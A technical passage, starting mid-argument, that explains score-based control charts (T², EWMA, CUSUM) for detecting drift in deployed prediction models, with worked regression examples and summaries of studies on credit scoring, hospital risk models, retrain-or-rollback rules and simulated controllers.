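Over the original range of x, the best straight line is still 5 + 16x, and the curvature raises the line's mean squared error only from 16 to 16.8. If the range of x then doubles, the average of x² − 1 rises from 0 to 3, and the mean score becomes (3, 0). The shift size is about 0.54, larger than the 0.31 from the real drift in the running example.

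Chen and colleagues argue that such an alarm may reflect the model's limited ability to generalise, and is therefore a reason to keep monitoring and updating it. The argument works well here because the line's mean squared error has risen to 37.8, and refitting it to the new range would reduce that to 28.8. The model needs attention even though P(Y|X) never changed. The argument does not cover the previous example, where refitting would gain very little because the straight line was correct and only the covariance changed.

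### Drift that the model cannot express

The same curve shows what the chart can miss. Let the true relationship start out as a straight line, and suppose it then acquires a curve of size c while the inputs stay the same:

$$y = 5 + 16x + c(x^2 - 1) + \varepsilon$$

This is concept drift. The average residual at a given x is now c(x² − 1), so the mean score is

$$E\left[c(x^2-1)\,(1,\ x)\right] = c\left(E[x^2] - 1,\ E[x^3] - E[x]\right) = (0,\ 0)$$

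The first component is zero because x has variance 1, and the second because x is spread evenly around zero. The mean squared error, however, rises by

$$c^2 E\left[(x^2-1)^2\right] = c^2(1.8 - 1) = 0.8c^2$$

With c = 4, it rises 80%, from 16 to 28.8. The chart's mean does not move because the pseudo-true parameter, the best straight line, does not change. Refitting the line would not help, but adding x² to the model would.

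T² rises a little because the larger residuals increase the variance of the scores. It would be above the limit about 3% of the time, so the chart would probably signal after several hundred cases, largely by chance. An EWMA of the squared errors, with the same λ and false-alarm rate, would signal after only about 50. The score-based chart beat error charts in simulations by Zhang and colleagues, but the drift in those simulations changed coefficients already in the model.

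One remedy is to monitor terms the model omits. Leaving x² out of a regression amounts to fixing its coefficient at zero. The log-likelihood still has a slope with respect to that coefficient, and this slope is proportional to the residual times x². Adding it to the score vector gives a shift size of 0.8 for c = 4. Each extra term also adds noise to T², so this works best for a few terms the operator has reason to suspect.

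Covariate shift can also hide drift. If the range of x halves, its variance falls to a quarter of its original value. A slope drop of 2 then raises the expected T² by only 0.016 instead of 0.25, far below the limit. Part of this reduction is reasonable, since a wrong slope does less harm over a narrow range. But T² still uses the old covariance matrix, which makes the increase a quarter of what it would be with the scores' current covariance.

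### Parameters left out of the chart

L1 regularisation (the lasso) penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty has no derivative at zero, so Zhang and colleagues suggest charting only the scores of the nonzero coefficients. They leave open whether this chart would detect the change if an input with a zero coefficient later became important.

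In linear regression, if a chart omits the score for the input whose coefficient changed, the remaining shift size depends on the correlation between the inputs. In the earlier regression with two inputs, whose correlation is 0.5, a chart of the unchanged input's score alone keeps only a quarter of the shift size. The same would happen if the lasso had dropped the changed input and its coefficient later rose from zero. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the shift size would be zero.

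The operator can usually avoid this problem by including the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each dropped coefficient. Only the penalty lacks a derivative, so computing these slopes takes little computation. They need not average zero over the training cases, because the penalty can hold a coefficient at zero even when a nonzero value would fit the data slightly better. The chart must therefore subtract their reference mean.

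Charts of a neural network's last layer can likewise miss an input that starts to matter only later. Chen and colleagues consider these charts sufficient for many engineering applications, but they note that updating only the last layer of a model fails if drift alters the dynamics that generate the features. A chart of the last layer may also miss part of such drift. They acknowledge, too, that monitoring only the next time step makes changes in longer-range predictions harder to detect.

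### Cases that depend on each other

A control limit set for independent cases is too low if neighbouring scores tend to be similar. Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart*, studied this problem for measurements that each depend partly on the one before. Their chart takes samples of 3, 7 or 15 consecutive measurements and computes T² from each sample's average, without smoothing over time. Its ARL was 370 for independent measurements and fell sharply as the dependence grew.

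For example, suppose there are two variables, successive values have a correlation of 0.7, and each sample contains three measurements. The variance of the sample mean is then 2.26 times what it would be with independent measurements, and the ARL drops from 370 to about 14 samples.

Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues restored the intended ARL by deriving the correct covariance matrix for the averages. Detection was still much slower than with independent data, because dependent measurements contain less information. With three variables, samples of 15 and a shift of half a noise standard deviation in each variable, the average delay was 2.2 samples for independent data and 67.8 for strongly dependent data.

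The usual alternative is to predict each measurement from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, which are independent if the time-series model is right. In one comparison with samples of three, this chart averaged 227.9 samples to signal, compared with 95.4 for the chart with the corrected covariance. The corrected chart signalled first in 67.7% of the simulations, and the prediction-error chart in 27.4%. The prediction-error chart is probably slower because a lasting shift soon becomes part of the prediction. If each value carries over 70% of the previous one's deviation, the prediction errors then show only 30% of the shift.

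The study assumes that separate samples are independent and does not use a MEWMA, so its figures do not transfer directly to a chart of scores. In a MEWMA with a long memory, the effects of even weak dependence between scores add up. In the running example, a correlation of 0.1 between successive scores that decays geometrically with lag would raise the false-alarm rate from 0.001 to about 0.0035, and a correlation of 0.3 would raise it to about 0.024.

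This problem arises when outcomes share a cause that the model leaves out, such as a factory closure. Similar inputs alone do not cause it. If a lender receives many applications from the same town in one week, but the model is correct and the borrowers default independently, the scores are uncorrelated because each has mean zero whatever came before. The operator can allow for shared causes with the held-out limit or with a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive cases. Adding recent outcomes to the model's inputs would also reduce the correlation, but it carries the same risk of absorbing part of the shift.

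### When predictions change the outcomes

Acting on a prediction can change the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of a complication. Clinicians treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and only 20% have the complication. Judged by these records, the model appears to overestimate the risk. If an operator refits it to them, it will predict a lower risk for such patients, and clinicians might then stop treating them.

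Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examine when it is valid to monitor only the patients who received standard care. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, and their mix changes as clinicians learn to trust or distrust the model. An overall error rate would change with it. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the chance of receiving standard care could correct for this, but nobody knows these chances exactly. Feng and colleagues instead monitor the risk at each level of prediction, which is valid under either of two assumptions:

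- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened under standard care. If clinicians also rely on other recorded information, the monitor must take that into account too.
- **Time-constant selection bias:** clinicians may use information that nobody records, but its effect must stay the same over time. Suppose patients with a given prediction have a 20% risk overall, and those left untreated have a 15% risk because clinicians spot some of the sicker ones. If the overall risk rises to 30%, the untreated patients' risk must rise to 25%. The monitor then sees the correct increase of 10 percentage points, though it would get the change in log-odds wrong.

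The monitor itself is a score-based CUSUM. It uses a small second model that relates outcomes to the predicted risk, so the first model can be of any kind. For each case i, it computes the gradient $s_i$ of the log-likelihood with respect to a possible change in this relationship. It then adds up the gradients from every possible starting point t′ to the present and keeps the largest total:

$$C_t = \max_{t' \le t}\ \left\lVert \sum_{i=t'}^{t} s_i \right\rVert$$

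If the original relationship is unknown, the monitor estimates it from earlier cases only. Feng and colleagues calculate the dynamic control limits by simulating outcomes for the patients who actually arrived, assuming that the relationship hasn't changed. They set the limits so that the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is, for example, 10%. Since the simulations use the actual predictions, the limits rise when a new mix of patients makes the scores more variable. This avoids the false alarms that a wider range of inputs caused in the running example, but the second model still has to describe the stable relationship correctly.

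In simulations with a target of 10%, the false-alarm rate was too high when few stable cases were available at the start, and approached the target as their number grew. Feng and colleagues then tested what delays or weakens detection:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Large drift, model continually retrained | Median alarm 80 observations later than without retraining |
| Smaller drift, model continually retrained | Alarm in fewer than half of the runs |
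| Clinicians treat nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk, drift mainly in high-risk patients | Much longer delay |
| Same treatment rule, drift equally strong at low and high risks | Little effect on the delay |
| Treatment habits change at the same moment as the drift, hiding part of it | Detection power down by 30% |

The missing alarms in the second row are not necessarily failures, because retraining often restored the model's calibration before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger an alarm. The third row is more worrying because, if clinicians follow the model closely, the patients for whom it is most influential drop out of the monitoring data.

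Feng and colleagues also applied the method to past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a random forest to predict nausea and vomiting after an operation, and counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019, with a false-alarm probability of 20%. The chart signalled in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May.

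The alarm is plausible, but a one-in-five chance of a false alarm makes it weak evidence. Its cause is also unclear. Feng and colleagues mention, as possible causes, the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health, a different mix of surgical patients and changes in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. The drug changes could undermine the analysis, which assumes that patients with the same prediction were equally likely to be treated whatever their true risk. If the new practice changed which patients remained untreated, the chart could signal even if the risk under standard care had not changed.

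### Outcomes that nobody observes

The problem is more extreme for lenders. Zhang and colleagues' credit-card data include only people who opened an account. Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the chart tracks P(Y|X) only among accepted customers.

Feng and colleagues relate their work to verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis in only some of the patients they test. Their two assumptions also apply to lending. If the lender decides using only the model's inputs, accepted applicants are representative of all applicants with the same inputs. If loan officers also use their own impressions, accepted applicants may be safer than rejected ones with the same inputs. This difference does little harm while the officers' habits stay the same, but a new approval policy could look like concept drift.

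Neither assumption helps where the lender has no outcomes at all. If it rejects everyone with a predicted default risk above 20%, and the relationship changes only for those applicants, the chart's data do not change. The lender could go on rejecting people who have become good customers. For hospitals, Feng and colleagues mention withholding the model's recommendations for randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical. A lender could similarly approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. It would lose money on some of these loans, but their outcomes would show whether the model is still right about the applicants it rejects.

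## What does an alarm reveal, and what should follow it?

T² combines the movements of all the score components into one squared distance, so an alarm doesn't show which parameters moved or in which direction. Separate charts of the components can show this if the analyst first removes the effect of correlated inputs. The operator then has to decide whether to look for a fault in the data, retrain the model, go back to an older version or wait.

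### Why raw scores can point to the wrong parameter

In linear regression, a change Δθ in the parameters moves the mean score to $E[XX^{T}]\Delta\theta/\sigma^2$. If the inputs are correlated, a change in one parameter therefore shifts several components of the mean score. The table uses the earlier regression, whose two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, with σ = 1.

| Change in the coefficients | Mean score |
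|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| (0.2, −0.1) | (0.15, 0) |

In the first row, the second score component moves although the second coefficient has not changed. In the second row, the second coefficient has fallen, but its score component stays at zero.

Zhang and colleagues undo the mixing by multiplying the mean score by the inverse of the matrix:

$$\Delta\theta = \sigma^2\left(E[XX^{T}]\right)^{-1} E_{\theta_1}[s]$$

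For the two inputs, the inverse is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & -2/3 \\ -2/3 & 4/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the mean score (0.2, 0.1), it gives 4/3 × 0.2 − 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the first coefficient and −2/3 × 0.2 + 4/3 × 0.1 = 0 for the second, which is exactly right. It also gives exactly the right answer for (0.15, 0), which is (0.2, −0.1).

For other models, the inverse Fisher information takes the place of this matrix. Each decoupled score is

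$$\tilde{s}_t = I^{-1} s_t, \qquad E_{\theta_1}[\tilde{s}_t] \approx \Delta\theta$$

In this method, called Fisher decoupling, an analyst can estimate I from the covariance matrix of the training scores or from the average curvature of the log-likelihood. The two estimates agree if the model is correct and was fitted without a penalty. With a penalty, the covariance matrix is used to estimate the change in the true parameters, while the curvature, which includes the penalty's curvature, is used to estimate the change in the parameters that a penalised fit would find.

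The lender with two groups of applicants shows how the approximation works in logistic regression. When heavily indebted borrowers' default rate rose from 10% to 22%, the mean score moved to (0.024, 0.024). The two components are equal, so they don't show whether the intercept or the debt coefficient changed. The decoupled mean is (0, 1.3), which correctly places the whole change in the debt coefficient. It overstates the coefficient's rise, which was 0.93, because the change is so large.

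Decoupling also adds noise. The decoupled scores have covariance $I^{-1}$, so with a correlation of 0.5 the variance of each component rises from 1 to 1.33. If only the first coefficient rises by 0.2, the shift size is 0.04 on its raw chart and 0.03 on its decoupled chart. With a correlation of 0.9, the shift size on the decoupled chart would be 0.008. The same effect gives regression coefficients large standard errors when inputs are highly correlated.

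A change in the inputs can make the old Fisher information matrix misleading. Suppose the first coefficient rises by 0.2 just as the correlation between the inputs disappears. The mean score is then (0.2, 0), and multiplying it by the old inverse gives (0.27, −0.13), which wrongly indicates that the second coefficient fell. An analyst who suspects covariate shift should recompute the Fisher information from recent inputs. In linear and logistic regression, this requires only the inputs and the fitted model.

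### A chart for each parameter

Each decoupled component gets its own EWMA chart with upper and lower limits. An average above the centre line suggests that the parameter has risen, and one below it suggests a fall. If λ is small, the average is approximately normally distributed, and the limits can be set a fixed number of standard deviations from the centre. With enough Phase I data, the analyst can instead use the α/2 and 1 − α/2 sample quantiles as the limits.

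In the running example, the decoupled scores are the residual times (1, x), and the limits for α = 0.001 are about ±0.98. After the drift, the expected averages move towards −1 for the intercept and −2 for the slope, which are the true changes in the mean line. The slope's chart reaches its lower limit after about 67 cases, slightly later than T². The intercept's chart settles close to its limit and may cross it only occasionally. An operator who looked only for crossings could therefore miss the change in the intercept, even though it is visible in the height of the chart.

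Many charts together give more false alarms than one. With 11 charts at α = 0.001, the chance that at least one is outside its limits at a given time can reach 1.1%. An operator who uses the charts as alarms, and not just to interpret a T² alarm, should divide α by the number of charts.

### What the credit data revealed

Zhang and colleagues applied these charts to the logistic regression in their credit-card study, where T² stayed above its limit from about March 2007. The clearest drift was in the intercept, whose decoupled chart rose throughout the period from 2006 to 2008 while its raw chart showed no obvious trend. A rising intercept means applicants with the same recorded characteristics had become more likely to default.

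The intercept's average was consistently above zero from about June 2006, nine months before the T² alarm, although it had not yet crossed its upper limit. The average reflected only about the last week of customers, so nine months on one side of zero is unlikely to be chance. But this is a hindsight reading of one of several charts. In the first few weeks, an operator would have had much weaker evidence.

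The T² chart's reference mean and control limit came from the 2006 data. If the relationship was already changing that year, the limit was probably too high and the alarm too late. Steady growth in new accounts could also have caused part of the rise, because defaulters enter the data first.

The coefficient of a risk score from one of the company's earlier models drifted downwards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the score deserved less weight over time, which assumes that its coefficient started out positive. Their explanation is plausible because the company had fitted the earlier model to even older data.

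The older score has a correlation of 0.45 with a credit bureau's score, and the raw charts for the two looked much alike. After decoupling, the bureau score's coefficient followed a different and less extreme path than the older score's. An analyst who relied on the raw charts might have concluded that both scores were losing their value in the same way.

Nobody knows the true coefficients in these data, so the charts can't be checked directly. A lender could refit the model to recent customers and compare the new coefficients with the old ones. The charts add to this comparison by showing when each coefficient began to change, which helps the lender decide how far back the new training data should go.

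### Why neural networks are harder to diagnose

A coefficient in a logistic regression describes the effect of a named input, but a weight inside a neural network usually has no such meaning. Different sets of weights can also give the same predictions, so the data may not show which weights changed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest component charts for the last layer only, where each weight describes the effect of one learned feature. However, a lender can learn little from an alarm for feature 17 unless someone can work out what feature 17 represents. Chen and colleagues list diagnosis as a possible extension of their method but have not yet demonstrated it. Their diagonal covariance matrix would also be an obstacle, because inverting it only rescales each component and does not remove the mixing.

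### Investigate, retrain, roll back or wait?

The first thing to rule out after an alarm is a fault in the data. If a software error starts to record every applicant's income as zero, the recorded inputs no longer predict defaults as before, and T² can rise. A model retrained on these records would learn to ignore income, even though income would be useful again once someone fixed the error. For regular seasonal drift, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding inputs that account for it.

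Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, turn the choice into a set of rules. Their system retrains only if three conditions hold:

- A drift detector has signalled.
- At least 70% of the outcomes in the planned training window have arrived.
- The current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount, 5 percentage points by default.

If the detector has signalled but another condition fails, the system keeps the current model, alerts a person and increases monitoring. A retrained model first handles 20% of new cases, until 300 of them have known outcomes. It then handles all new cases, and the old model stays in reserve until another 600 outcomes have arrived. The system rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, does worse than always predicting the most common outcome, or receives corrupted inputs. If corrupted inputs caused the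 rollback, the system blocks retraining until the data have been clean for a while or a time limit expires.

The accuracy condition needs adjusting for a T² chart. In the contract-renewal example, the error rate stayed at 20% while every predicted probability became wrong, so this rule would never permit retraining. A company that uses the probabilities should measure the loss in log-likelihood instead. If the model was correct before the change and the change is small, half of the rise in T², once it settles, roughly estimates this loss per case.

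Sadeghian and colleagues compared their rules with simpler policies on eight public data streams and five partly simulated ones. They used a detector based on prediction errors, and scored each policy by its correct predictions minus the cost of its actions. The results were mixed:

- When a retrain cost as much as one wrong prediction, the best or joint best policy on every stream was to retrain either at fixed intervals or at every alarm.
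- At higher costs, the rules beat both of these policies and never retraining on four of the 13 streams, each within a limited range. On one stream, the range was from 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retrain.
- On the partly simulated streams, the rules led to between an eighth and a third as many retrains before the true drift as retraining at every alarm.
- When a retrain cost one wrong prediction, removing the trial period, and with it every rollback, improved the score on 11 streams. The trials had rejected many models that would have been useful.
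- On a stream with subtle data corruption, rollbacks occurred, but the rules still scored about 26,000 correct predictions fewer than retraining at every alarm, out of 539,000 cases.

These results favor a simple response when retraining is cheap. They may not hold for a bank that must review and document every new model, because one retrain could cost as much as hundreds of wrong predictions. The 13 streams also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because 12 of them come from only five original datasets.

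Slow outcomes make live trials impractical for some operators. The rules require an operator to wait for outcomes three times, once before retraining and once in each of the trial's two stages. The credit-card lender, whose outcomes take nine months, would wait at least 27 months. Such a lender can instead compare the old and new models on recent cases with known outcomes, as long as it did not use those cases for retraining.

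Waiting is reasonable if the evidence is weak or the harm is small. Zhang and colleagues note that adapting a model while the relationship is stable can worsen its predictions and waste computing time. They suggest turning on adaptive learning only after the chart has signalled.

### A retrained model needs a new chart

Retraining changes the parameters at which the software computes the scores, so the old reference mean, covariance matrix and control limit no longer apply. Suppose the analyst in the running example refits the line to 2,000 cases from after the drift. The new line is right on average, but the mixture of two relationships has raised the residual variance from 16 to 21 and made the score components correlated. If the analyst kept the old covariance matrix and limit, T² would exceed the limit about 0.8% of the time, eight times the intended rate, even with no further change.

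The choice of training data also matters. If half of the 2,000 cases came from before the drift, the refitted line would be about y = 4.5 + 15x, halfway between the old relationship and the new one. Its scores would average zero over the training data but not over new cases, which follow y = 4 + 14x on average. A chart that uses the training mean as its reference would probably signal again. If it used the mean score of new cases instead, it would not reveal the poor fit.

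Setting the control limit from held-out data requires more stable data after retraining, and the chart can't operate while the analyst collects them. The nested bootstrap avoids this wait by setting the limit from the retraining data.

### Automatic updates inside a controller

Chen and colleagues automated the whole sequence for a simulated system with two state variables. A neural network predicts the system's next ten steps. At each step, a controller uses these predictions to plan a series of inputs that should keep one state close to a target path and both states within set limits. It applies the first input, then plans again.

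The network predicts three percentiles of two states at ten future steps, for a total of 60 outputs. The appended linear layer therefore has 60² = 3,600 weights, and their gradients are the score components. Only the gradients for the next step's predictions, about 360 of them, can be nonzero. With λ = 0.05, calibration takes 200 stable steps to estimate the gradients' mean and variances and another 500 to fit the limit.

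The main run lasts 3,000 steps. At step 200, the system's dynamics change and its random noise disappears. At step 1,500, the dynamics change again and noise affects both states.

| Event | First change | Second change |
|---|---:|---:|
| System changes | 200 | 1500 |
| T² chart signals | 207 | 1513 |
| Updated model takes over | 356 | 1663 |
| Recalibrated chart starts | 1056 | 2363 |

The two detections took only 7 and 13 steps. After each alarm, the system waited ten steps, then collected 100 steps of data for training and another 30 for testing the updated model. The update used low-rank adaptation, which trained 2,670 parameters and left the network's original 187,278 unchanged.

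The test compares the prediction losses of the old and updated models on the same 30 cases. It resamples the differences in blocks of three consecutive cases, since neighbouring differences may be related. The updated model replaces the old one only if its average loss is significantly lower at the 5% level. Otherwise, training continues with more data. After three failures in a row, the system can stop and request human help.

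Recalibration takes much longer than detection or training. The chart was inactive from step 207 to step 1056 and again from step 1513 to step 2363, a total of 1,699 steps, or 57% of the run. If the system had changed again at step 700, no chart would have been running to detect it. The new calibration data would also have included the change, which could have made the new limit too high.

Chen and colleagues assume that changes are rare and that a drastic change does not soon follow another. If this assumption fails, they say, the test will keep an unsuitable model out of use. But that protection ends when the updated model takes over, so it doesn't cover the 700 steps of recalibration that follow. A simple chart of prediction errors, even with a rough limit, could cover part of that period.

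With alarm-triggered updates, the outdated model continued to control the system for about 150 steps after each alarm. Over the whole run, updating the last layer or the low-rank matrices at every step generally led to smaller tracking errors and fewer limit violations than waiting for an alarm. Updating the entire network at every step performed worst of all the update methods.

### False alarms and missed changes after an update

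Every run began with the same model and calibration, so the chart detected the first change at step 207 in all 30 runs with each update method. The table shows how many runs had problems after the first update.

| Parameters updated | False alarm before the second change | Second change missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-rank matrices | 0 | 0 |
| Last layer | 0 | 0 |
| Entire network, with the test | 7 | 9 |
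| Entire network, without the test | 9 | 12 |

Updating the entire network made the next chart unreliable, with both false alarms and missed changes. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the network overfitted its 100 new training steps, which made the gradients more variable and the second change harder to distinguish. Their accuracy figures for this method exclude the runs that missed the second change, so the figures overstate its performance.

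The table also makes the last layer look better than it was. Those runs took much longer to detect the second change, and most had a false alarm after the second recalibration, which was rare with low-rank adaptation. Low-rank adaptation was clearly the best of the three here, though with zero misses in 30 runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Testing an updated model before it replaced the old one had little effect on the accuracy of most methods. The test helped most when the entire network was updated, where it made violations of the limits less variable. A trial or test seems most useful when the update procedure often produces bad models. If most updates are good, as in many of the streams that Sadeghian and colleagues studied, it mainly delays them.

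### The metal-printing simulation

The second example is a simulated printer that builds a steel square in ten layers by melting metal with a laser. The network predicts the temperature and depth of the melted pool, and the controller adjusts the laser's power. Between steps 2000 and 2200, Chen and colleagues gradually replaced 7.3% of the stainless steel with another steel, which changed how the material conducts and stores heat.

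In the first test, the controller only had to follow a target temperature. The chart signalled 239 steps after the material began to change, shortly before the temperature visibly departed from its target. The average temperature error was 35 K when the model was updated after each alarm, 43 K when it was updated at every step, and 57 K when it was never updated. The version updated at every step was unstable even before the material changed, which supports the advice not to adapt a model that still works.

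The chart signalled again at step 4871, although the material had not changed further. Chen and colleagues attribute this signal to the rising nozzle, which took the printer into conditions that the recent training data barely covered. The covariate shift exposed an imperfect model, but the alarm was still useful because the next update improved the predictions.

The second test also limited the depth of the melted pool. The chart took about 300 steps to detect the drift, then triggered three updates during the print. With these updates, the pool was too deep in 15.5% of the steps where the limit applied, compared with 18% when the model was updated at every step and 46% when it was never updated. The difference between the two update methods is small for a single simulated print, but both did much better than no updates.

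Even in the best result, the pool exceeded the limit 15.5% of the time, far above the controller's target of at most 5%. That figure includes the periods when the controller was still using the outdated model. Each alarm suspended the chart for roughly 1,100 of the print's 6,000 steps, and the print ended before the last recalibration was complete.
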